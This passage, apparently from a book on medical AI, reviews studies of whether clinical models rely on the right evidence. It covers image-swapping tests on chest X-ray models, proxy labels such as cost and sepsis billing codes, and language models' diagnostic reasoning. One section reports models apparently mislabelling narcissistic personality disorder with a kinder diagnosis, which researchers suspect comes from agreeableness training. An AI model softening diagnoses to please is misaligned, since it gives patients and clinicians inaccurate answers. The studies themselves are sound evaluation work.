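The researchers trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording and structure of the questions evidently gave away many answers, so outscoring radiologists on such a test is not evidence that a model can read X-rays.

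In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues swapped X-rays as Restrepo and colleagues did, but in two ways. In one, the new X-ray came from a patient with the same label for the finding in question, so a correct answer should stay the same. In the other, it came from a patient with the opposite label, so the answer should change.

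| System | Correct answers kept, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 100% | 0% | 55.3% |

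Whenever LLaVA-Med, a medical model, gave an answer, it was "yes". Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so they didn't track whether the finding was present. Both scored lower than the text-only model, which received no image. On questions where the finding was always present, always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. The text-only model scored 91.8% on these questions, higher than every vision-language model that used the image.

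The first three models clearly use the image, but they changed only about half of their correct answers when the label changed. Limited skill at reading X-rays probably explains most of this shortfall, though heavy reliance on the question's wording could produce the same pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues included a classifier that receives only the image and so can't rely on the wording, and it changed just 59.5% of its correct answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

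How much a system relies on the image also depends on the finding. The systems that used the image changed between 66.7% and 91.6% of their correct answers for pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, three of the four changed fewer than 6%, so a hospital would have to test each finding separately.

Replacing the X-ray with a picture of a cat has the same weakness as using the blank images in *PSF-Med*. The three vision-language models that used X-rays never answered "yes" about the cat, and Gemma mostly refused to answer, explaining that "there is no chest".

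Developers can train models to depend more on the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found that replacing the image lowered models' scores by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 on general ones. The researchers then penalised a model during training if its answer stayed the same after they swapped in a similar but wrong image. Average accuracy rose by 6.7 points. However, the comparison used only 400 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the training data overlapped with the benchmarks.

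### Testing for a concept that clinicians name

Swapping images shows whether a model's answer depends on the image, but not whether it depends on the sign a clinician would look for. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced *concept activation vectors* to test this. A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, and random images for comparison. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets by their embeddings at one layer of the model. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction in which embeddings become more like those of the concept images.

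The next step is to check whether moving an image's embedding in that direction would raise the model's score for a diagnosis:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the embedding of image x, h turns an embedding into the score for the diagnosis, and ∇h is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the embedding. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the score rises 2 per unit of the first and falls 1 per unit of the second, and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more of the concept would raise the score. The final result is the share of images with that diagnosis for which S is positive. Because even a meaningless direction gives some result, the researchers repeat the procedure with random images in place of the concept images.

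Kim and colleagues applied the method to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. For the most severe grade, the method gave high scores to the signs that a specialist considered relevant. But the model often graded mild disease as moderate. The method's results suggested that this was because the model's score for mild disease also depended on a combination of bleeding and bulging vessels, which doctors associate with moderate disease. The specialist said she would want the model to give this sign less weight when grading mild disease.

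*Explaining Explainability* (2024) identifies several ways the method can mislead. The vector for a concept can represent different aspects of it at different layers, so a result from one layer may not hold at another. The vector can also depend on where in the image the concept appears. The most serious problem for medicine is that concepts become entangled when they occur together. If most example images of a collapsed lung contain a drain, the vector will partly point towards drains. A model that detects only the drain could then score highly for "collapsed lung".

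The paper illustrates these problems with an earlier skin cancer study that relied on a single layer and tested opposites, such as regular and irregular streaks. A vector for irregular streaks may mostly represent streaks of any kind. If so, it should be very similar to the vector for regular streaks, which would be easy to check. But no check can make up for leaving a concept untested, and a researcher who tested only the signs in a textbook would have missed the laterality markers.

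### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Saliency maps don't require a list of concepts, which makes them popular for finding unexpected cues. Researchers can also compare the highlighted region with a radiologist's outline of the abnormality. A common score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the outline covers 100 square millimetres, the highlighted region covers 200 and they share 60, the score is 60/240, or 0.25.

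Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines and had other radiologists do the same task as a human benchmark. All seven methods located abnormalities significantly less well than the radiologists. For the best method, the gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, such as a thin rim of air beside a lung.

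A poor match between the map and the diseased area can mean that the classifier relies on the wrong region, or that the map misrepresents what the classifier relies on. A map could also highlight the correct part of the chest when the classifier is relying on a chest drain, which often lies right beside the trapped air.

Covering the outlined region is a more direct test. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked and counted how many correct answers changed. They then did the same with an equally large area elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. Blacking out the marked region changed 33.5% of MedGemma's correct answers, while blacking out the other area changed 15.3%. For Qwen, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%, so most of the effect came from having a black rectangle anywhere in the image. Models were no more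 confident in answers that depended on the marked region than in those that didn't.

Most correct answers did not change when the region that should have justified them was hidden. Some of these answers were still justified, because many patients had a second affected region that stayed visible. Among patients with only one marked region, Gemma changed 37.6% of its correct answers, compared with 29.8% overall. The rectangle covering the region can also reveal the answer, since a box drawn around an enlarged heart will also be large. Still, the image-only classifier, which was more accurate than any of the vision-language models, changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It may recognise diseases largely from their wider effects on the chest, or from features unrelated to the disease. Three radiologists viewed the same altered images, and such comparisons are the best way to tell how much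 a correct answer should depend on the hidden region.

### A pattern that pathologists learned from a model

A model can also depart from clinicians' concepts in a useful way. In colon cancer, one found something that pathologists hadn't been looking for.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model on tissue slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of colorectal cancer. Its AUROC for five-year survival was modest, at about 0.70 on two separate sets of patients, but the model added information to what doctors already recorded. Standard features, such as how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in its predictions.

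To find out what explained the rest, the researchers used another network to group small patches of tissue by appearance. The group most strongly linked to a poor prognosis showed clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat. People could also identify this pattern, with an accuracy of 87.0% to 95.5%.

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) then tested whether the pattern was useful without the model. Two pathologists looked for it on slides from 258 patients at an Italian university. They agreed 90% of the time on whether it was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69, which is better than the two radiologists' agreement on the similarity of chest X-rays. After accounting for the stage of the cancer, patients with the pattern died at 1.55 times the rate of patients without it (95%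 confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). When the pattern was widespread, the ratio was 1.87.

The lower end of the first interval is close to 1, so the true effect could be small. All the patients came from one centre. The pattern may also overlap with features pathologists already assess, such as how deeply a tumour has grown into the surrounding tissue. But the pathologists learned a new category from a machine, applied it fairly consistently, and found that it helped predict survival.

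### When a mismatch is an error

The tumour pattern and the chest drain were both cues that a model used and clinicians initially did not. The difference between them can't simply be whether the cue works at a new hospital, because the drain predicts pneumothorax almost everywhere.

A more useful test is to ask why the cue predicts the label. The drain predicts it because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so another doctor would gain nothing by learning to look for it. The tumour pattern is part of the disease, and it predicted later deaths, which didn't depend on a pathologist's opinion. Using deaths as labels isn't a complete safeguard, because if one hospital treats sicker patients, the marks left by its scanner will also predict death. It therefore matters that people found the pattern themselves in new patients, and that it still predicted survival after they accounted for stage.

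Researchers can use the same tools to look for errors and discoveries. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders, such as those Wesp and colleagues fitted to scans, are most useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, which could include new predictors of health or spurious correlations. A feature and its name aren't enough to tell whether it is a real predictor or a spurious correlation. Someone has to investigate where the cue comes from, and until then it is safer for a hospital to assume that an unfamiliar cue is an error.

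### Diagnosing through named findings

Instead of searching a finished model for clinical concepts, developers can build the model around them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model first predicts a list of named findings and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of predicted findings, and ŷ is the predicted diagnosis. The second step does not receive the image. Experts usually choose the findings before training, but Peng and colleagues note that language models now sometimes propose them.

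Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays. The model predicted ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict the severity grade a radiologist would give the osteoarthritis. This grade does not measure pain. The model's typical error was between about 0.42 and 0.44 of a grade, depending on how they trained it, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so restricting the model to clinical findings did not reduce accuracy on this task.

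The design also lets a clinician correct the model. Suppose it calculates severity as 0.5 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs, with each finding graded from 0 to 3 (the numbers are invented). It grades the narrowing as 2 and the spurs as 1, which gives a severity of 2.5. If a radiologist examines the X-ray and changes the narrowing to 1, the severity becomes 1.7. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted findings with the ones radiologists had recorded. Correcting just two findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

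A model usually gives each named finding a decimal score, and small differences in that score can carry information that the finding's name doesn't describe. This problem is called *leakage*. For instance, the model might score bone spurs as 0.90 when the X-ray comes from a hospital with mild cases and as 0.94 when it comes from one with severe cases. A radiologist would read both scores as "spurs present", but the second step could learn to predict more severe disease from 0.94. The prediction would then depend partly on the hospital, through a score labelled as bone spurs. If the radiologist changed the score to 1, she would also remove the hidden information, and the diagnosis might change for a reason she couldn't see.

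Leakage is most likely when developers train both steps together, because packing useful information into the findings then improves the model's predictions. Developers can prevent the second step from learning the code by training it on radiologists' recorded findings instead of the model's own scores. In the knee study, this version had an error of about 0.44, still no worse than the ordinary network. Rounding each finding to "present" or "absent" also removes most of the hidden information. Either remedy can reduce accuracy if the list of findings is incomplete. For example, a list written before the colon cancer study would not have included tumour cells beside fat.

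Even a bottleneck without leakage can predict a finding correctly without detecting it. The classifier in *PRISM* still predicted devices after they had been removed from the image, and a knee model could similarly predict bone spurs because the joint space was narrow. The radiologist would then see two findings that seemed to support the diagnosis independently, although the model had detected only one. Developers could check for this by editing the spurs out of an X-ray and seeing whether the score for spurs falls while the score for narrowing stays the same.

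## Training labels that stand for something other than illness

A model built around named findings is limited in what it can use to reach its output, but it still predicts its training label, such as the radiologist's grade in the knee study. Hospital databases have no column for how ill someone is, so a model trained on health records can't learn to predict illness directly. Developers pick a proxy label instead, such as spending, a billing code or the time of a first antibiotic.

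For a common type of training, which minimises the average squared error, the best possible prediction for a patient with record x is

f(x) = E[Y | x]

A perfect model predicts the average of its training label among patients with the same record. If the label is next year's medical spending, the model predicts spending, even if its maker calls the output a health risk score. More data brings the model's predictions closer to the average label, but may not make them a better measure of illness.

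Label errors do little harm if they are unrelated to anything in the record and average out to zero. But if they depend on something in the record, such as how often a patient manages to see a doctor, the model learns them too.

### Two equally sick patients

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Joan and Maria both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease, and are equally sick. Joan has paid sick leave and lives near a hospital, and her insurer spent $12,000 on her care last year. Maria loses wages whenever she sees a doctor and travels an hour by bus to get there, and her insurer spent $5,000. A model trained to predict next year's spending has learned this rule:

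predicted spending = $1,000 + 0.5 × last year's spending + $1,500 × number of recorded conditions

The model predicts $11,500 for Joan and $8,000 for Maria. If the hospital offers a dedicated nurse to everyone whose prediction is above $10,000, only Joan gets one. If the insurer then spends exactly these amounts, the model has made no mistakes in predicting its label. If Maria had also missed the blood test that revealed her kidney disease, her record would list only two conditions, and her prediction would fall to $6,500.

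If Black patients face Maria's obstacles more often, they will tend to get lower scores than equally sick white patients, even though the rule doesn't mention race.

### Spending in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that a widely used commercial algorithm had this flaw. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their total medical costs for the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs automatically qualified for consideration, and primary care doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

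Outside researchers rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and training label together with what later happened to the patients. Obermeyer and his colleagues had all of these for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They compared the costs and health of Black and white patients who had the same score.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The algorithm would still have looked fair to a developer who checked its predictions only against costs, the label it was trained on. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

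The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so being uninsured can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other causes, including transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. The count of conditions is also a proxy for health. It relies on diagnosis codes, and people who see doctors less often may receive fewer of them. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in health could be larger than the gap measured by the count.

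To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better label alone would not produce the same increase, because the simulation used health information from the year being predicted, which no algorithm has in advance.

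Their second experiment better shows what a developer could do. They trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the top 3% of patients according to each model.

| Training label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
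| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The selected patients also accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to an insurer that wants to save money. Predicting costs was therefore defensible, and it was standard in the industry. But the programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises and don't lower all kinds of costs, so chronic conditions are a better label even for saving money.

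Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment and could have corrected for the bias in the scores, but there is little evidence that they did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors undid a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

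### When sepsis begins

Developers of sepsis models also have to decide when the illness starts. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset to when clinicians intervened. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could predict this label well partly by detecting that a doctor had already started treatment, when a warning is of little use.

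*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes alone. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

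Kennedy reports in *Epic Sepsis Model Predictions May Have Limited Clinical Utility* that a later University of Michigan study found the Epic sepsis model's accuracy depended heavily on whether the researchers counted predictions made after a patient already met the criteria for sepsis. The model may have flagged some patients only after their doctors had recognised the illness.

The label alone can't explain how well a model performs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the same model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

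When a further study found the alerts less timely, Epic replied that each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and that a lower one gives earlier warnings (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*). The company had also built a second version of the model, which it began developing in February 2021, before Wong's study came out. This version uses the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Epic added that sepsis has no single accepted definition, which is fair given how much physicians disagreed about the sepsis vignettes.

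*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

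It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the new label, because Epic also switched to a different type of model and each site tuned it on its own past patients. The researchers also identified cases with Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had adopted for the new version, which gave that version an advantage. But the new version was still better when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC was then between 0.80 and 0.90, so it can't merely be detecting treatment.

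The new label still depends on what doctors suspect. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis if organ damage coincided with a suspected infection, and an infection counted as suspected only if someone took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody suspected a patient's infection, the patient counted as free of sepsis, and a correct warning counted as a false alarm.

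The alerts could also influence the label, because an alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which could then make the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, which they take as reassuring. But the old version had also sent alerts, so the earlier rates may include the same effect.

Even a correct Sepsis-3 label may not give the right time for a warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) used vignettes to survey 153 clinicians at three medical centres, and found that they would treat patients at times that differed from the label's onset times. A developer who wants to prompt treatment could train on the clinicians' recommended times instead, although clinicians would presumably disagree about those too.

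### Learning from patients' pain

Labels based on costs, codes or antibiotic prescriptions record what the health system did. Developers can also use patients' own reports of their illness, and research on knee pain shows how much difference this can make.

Doctors commonly grade osteoarthritis of the knee from an X-ray, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. The grade predicts pain poorly. Black patients in the US report considerably more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, which seemed to imply that the extra pain had a cause outside the knee, such as stress.

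Two of the researchers who studied the cost algorithm later helped to test this explanation. Their team trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 people to predict how much pain each person had reported in that knee. They tested it on 1,295 other people, among whom Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's predictions also accounted for more of the extra pain of people with lower incomes (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and of those without a college degree (30%, compared with 8%).

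A pain score reflects everything that affects how someone feels, including stress. But the network received only an X-ray, so it could learn to predict only the part of pain that correlates with something visible in the image. Its success suggests that many of these patients have something painful in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

The network may also have detected race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. The team found that the network's predictions were still informative after controlling for race, and that it predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. So the network detected more than race, but race could still account for part of the 43%.

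In a further experiment, the team trained a network without any Black patients' data, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference could come from painful signs that are more common in Black patients' knees, from race itself, or from both.

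Nobody knows what the signs are. The grade and other features that radiologists commonly measure explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the rest remains unexplained. The predictions are also a weak measure of pain, since they explained only 16% of the variation in it, compared with 10% for the grade.

The grade influences who gets a knee replacement. If doctors used the network's measure instead and classified the same total number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The team calls this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

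The radiologist's grade measures a disease as medicine defined it in one population, and the pain score measures part of the illness. Which one a model should learn depends on the decision it will inform. A surgeon who operates to relieve pain needs to know what in the knee hurts, but someone testing a drug to protect cartilage needs a measure of damage. Patients' reports can also mislead. If one group tends to play down pain, a network trained on their answers will rate their knees as healthier than they are.

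Sometimes neither the clinician's concept of illness nor the patient's is quite the right target. The hospital with the care programme wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from it. It assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, but an extra nurse may not be able to help some very sick people.

### Word counts in place of disease rates

In a language model's main training, the label is the next fragment of text rather than a diagnosis. What the model learns about who gets a disease therefore depends on how often writers mention the disease and a group of people together.

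Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups of equal size, but 80% of the passages about it that identify a patient's group refer to the first. This could happen because the best-known studies recruited from that group, or because writers mention a patient's group only when they find it notable. A model that reproduces the text will associate the disease with the first group four times as often as with the second, and training it to predict the text better won't correct this.

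The error can affect diagnosis. In the earlier example of a possible blood clot, a swollen calf raised the probability from 20% to 60%. If a model started from 5% because texts seldom link clots with patients like this one, the same finding would raise the probability to only 24%, and the model might not recommend a scan.

Researchers can test what a model has learned by choosing diseases for which word counts and disease rates point to different groups, then checking which the model's output matches. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the Gemma model that portrayed most of its invented cocaine patients as Black got this skew from word counts or from later training. However, disease rates usually count only diagnosed patients, so a group with poor access to doctors will seem healthier than it is.

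### Checking a label

The cost study suggests a check that any hospital could run without seeing inside an algorithm. Among patients with the same score, the hospital would compare groups on a measure of illness that the developer didn't use as the label. Training models on several plausible labels is also worthwhile, because it shows how the choice of label changes which patients are selected. NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, says the researchers offered to help remove bias from other health care algorithms for free.

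There is some evidence that such checks lead to improvements. When the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Part of this improvement is expected, because the new label included health and the result was judged on a measure of health. The figure doesn't show that any patient became healthier.

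Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the sepsis model on their own patients, and note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. A local test would show that a model works badly on a hospital's patients, but it can't detect a bad label if the hospital tests against that same label. For example, the cost algorithm would have passed a local test that compared its predictions with patients' actual costs.

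Doctors can also check labels by reading patients' records. The researchers treat this as the standard for sepsis, and acknowledge that the automated Sepsis-3 labels don't match the doctors' judgments perfectly. Several doctors should read each record, since they may disagree, as the two radiologists did about chest X-rays.

None of these checks measures whether patients do better, and the 2026 sepsis study wasn't designed to either. A health system could find out by introducing a new label at randomly chosen clinics first and comparing deaths and emergency admissions with those at the other clinics.

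## Models' diagnoses and reasons beside those of clinicians

Checking labels against patients' records takes doctors a long time, and language models might be able to do part of the reading. That would work only if a model and a trained reader found the same symptoms in the same note.

### Finding symptoms in doctors' notes

In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on emergency department notes for patients with COVID-19. The models had to identify which of 11 symptoms, such as cough, fever and loss of smell, each patient had. Keyword search isn't enough for this task, because a note may include an instruction to use an inhaler "as needed for difficulty breathing" without reporting that the patient is short of breath.

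The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of listed symptoms that are correct) and *recall* (the share of correct symptoms that the model lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a set of notes contains 100 symptoms and a model lists 95, of which 90 are correct, its precision is 94.7%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 92.3%.

On 202 notes from a Boston children's hospital, GPT-4 scored 91.4% and the weakest model, Llama 2, scored 81.7%. The billing codes for the same visits scored 45.1%, so they would be poor labels for training a model to recognize symptoms. On 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana, GPT-4 scored 94.0% with no adjustment, and the billing codes scored 26.9%.

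The human reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.96, compared with 0.29 in the sepsis survey. They had first gone through several rounds of reading notes separately, discussing disagreements and rewriting the rules for what counted as each symptom. GPT-4 did best with a prompt that included some of these rules, but GPT-3.5 scored 90.0% with a prompt that only told it to act as a chart reviewer. The models therefore seem to have learned much of what reviewers mean by "cough" or "fatigue" from ordinary training.

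All four models are old, and the symptoms are common and have fairly clear boundaries. A clinician had already turned each patient's account into a note, which is probably the harder step.

### What accuracy leaves out

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with 40,762 answers from qualified physicians. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and diagnose cases. Four of the five models beat the average physician. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists 49% of the time, and the models' rates ranged from 34% to 54%.

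The comparison somewhat favours the models, because each had to list five diagnoses while physicians could stop at one. But the models date from early 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

Accuracy measures how often a model matches an answer key, which is little evidence of whether it agrees with doctors. If a model and a doctor each get 60 cases out of 100 right, they may both be right on as few as 20. In 46% to 51% of cases in this study, a physician and a model ranked the correct diagnosis differently, or only one of them listed it. Even perfect agreement would show only that they give the same diagnoses to the same cases. Models can name diseases well and still interpret a new finding differently from doctors, as they did on the script concordance tests.

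### Which facts settle a prediction

One way to compare a model's reasons with a clinician's is to identify the facts about a patient that were enough to determine the model's prediction. An *abductive explanation* is a set of facts that guarantees the prediction, so every patient who shares them gets the same prediction, however different they are in other ways. Removing any one fact from the set would break the guarantee.

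Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: crushing chest pain, a typical change on the heart tracing, and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A woman has all three. Any two are enough for the diagnosis, so it has three abductive explanations, one for each pair. Two include the heart tracing, but the third, pain plus troponin, leaves it out even if cardiologists regard it as decisive.

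Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use this idea to test whether models rely on critical symptoms, meaning those sufficient for a clinician to make a diagnosis. They hide the critical symptoms and check whether the remaining facts about the patient still guarantee the prediction. If they do, the model didn't need the critical symptoms, and the case counts as misaligned. The case of the woman with the heart attack would count as misaligned, which seems too strict, since a good cardiologist could also reach the diagnosis in more than one way. Sonna and Grastien also propose a looser standard, which requires only one explanation to contain the critical symptoms.

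They applied the strict standard to simple classifiers on two public datasets. All the classifiers gave the expected diagnosis in every critical case. In the breast cancer data, even the best-aligned classifier met the standard in only about 14% of the 180 critical cases. In the heart disease data, the classifiers met it in roughly 86% to 94% of the 37 critical cases.

These figures don't measure agreement with clinicians, because no clinician chose the critical facts. Instead, Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations of facts that occurred only in patients with a positive label. The breast cancer labels also appear to be reversed. The "positive" cases tend to have small cell nuclei with smooth outlines, which usually suggest a harmless tumour. There are also 357 of these cases, the same as the number of benign tumours in this widely used dataset. The heart disease labels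 need the same check. The method is sound, but it would be much more informative if cardiologists or oncologists supplied the critical facts.

A third dataset came from a survey of technology workers, and its label was whether someone had sought treatment for their mental health. Being a US citizen had the most influence on positive predictions in two of the classifiers, and having medical coverage had the most in the third. Like the algorithm that predicted medical costs, these classifiers had partly learned who gets care.

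Abductive explanations work best for models with a short list of yes-or-no inputs. Computing them for a language model that reads pages of notes would be impractical, so researchers usually examine the reasons the model writes instead.

### Personality disorders in patients' own words

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) compared the written reasons of 16 language models with those of three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists. All read transcripts of long interviews in which seven Polish people told their life stories. Three of the seven had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships, three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Each model read each story three times.

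The experts were right about half the time, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 71% of the time. Twelve of the 16 models scored 57%, or four stories out of seven. A model would get this score if it recognised all three borderline cases and the healthy person but missed every narcissistic case, and most of them did nearly that. Models identified 98% of the borderline cases but only 3.5% of the narcissistic ones, while the experts identified 67% and 33%. With more narcissistic patients in the sample, the experts could easily have scored higher than the models.

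The researchers suspect that models avoid "narcissistic" because the word is an insult and developers train models to be agreeable. This has some support, since the models rated the severity of the narcissistic cases correctly more often than the experts did (41% against 22%). The models may have detected that something was wrong and given it a kinder name. Researchers could test this by describing the same disorder to them under a neutral label and checking whether the models identify it.

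The models' explanations often used words like "patterns", "persistent" and "rigid", while the experts wrote more about the patient's sense of self, relationships and experience of time. The experts rated their confidence as "guessing" for 19% of their diagnoses, a rating the models never used.

Much of the difference between the models and the experts could be writing style, so it doesn't show that the models lacked the experts' concepts. Two experts copied passages from the transcript and others wrote very little, while the models filled the space available. The experts also hardly shared a concept among themselves, at least when they had only a transcript, since their agreement on the diagnoses was low (kappa = 0.11).

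Llama 3.3 tied for third place in accuracy even though its Polish explanations contained invented words and stray fragments. The response form asked for the diagnosis before the reasons, so the garbled explanations could not have led Llama to its correct diagnoses.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A model that writes its reasoning before its answer can at least use that reasoning. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested whether this helps on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. They ran 95 models with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of them. The drop was small for the best models (1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash) and larger for weaker ones. Step-by-step reasoning had improved accuracy in the study of patients' voices, but that study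 used exam questions, which are tidier than hospital notes.

Wu and colleagues then examined whether reasoning works better when it sticks to the facts in the note. They used software to extract the medical concepts from each note and from the model's reasoning, and calculated

coverage = concepts in both / concepts in the note

If a note contains ten concepts and the reasoning includes six of them, coverage is 0.6. When coverage was higher, answers were more accurate and reasoning reduced accuracy less.

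When the models answered the same notes without writing any reasoning, their scores also rose with coverage, so the notes with high coverage were probably easier to begin with. The link between coverage and scores therefore doesn't show that better coverage produces better answers. A model can also raise its coverage by copying out the note.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, judged that 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning contained unsupported claims, compared with 27.5% for Me-LLaMA, a medical model. Me-LLaMA also left out important facts 87.8% of the time. A clinical expert who checked a sample largely agreed with o3's judgements. The expert review also found that some models treated a patient's past condition as a current one, whereas a doctor who reads "history of pneumonia" doesn't conclude that the patient has pneumonia today.

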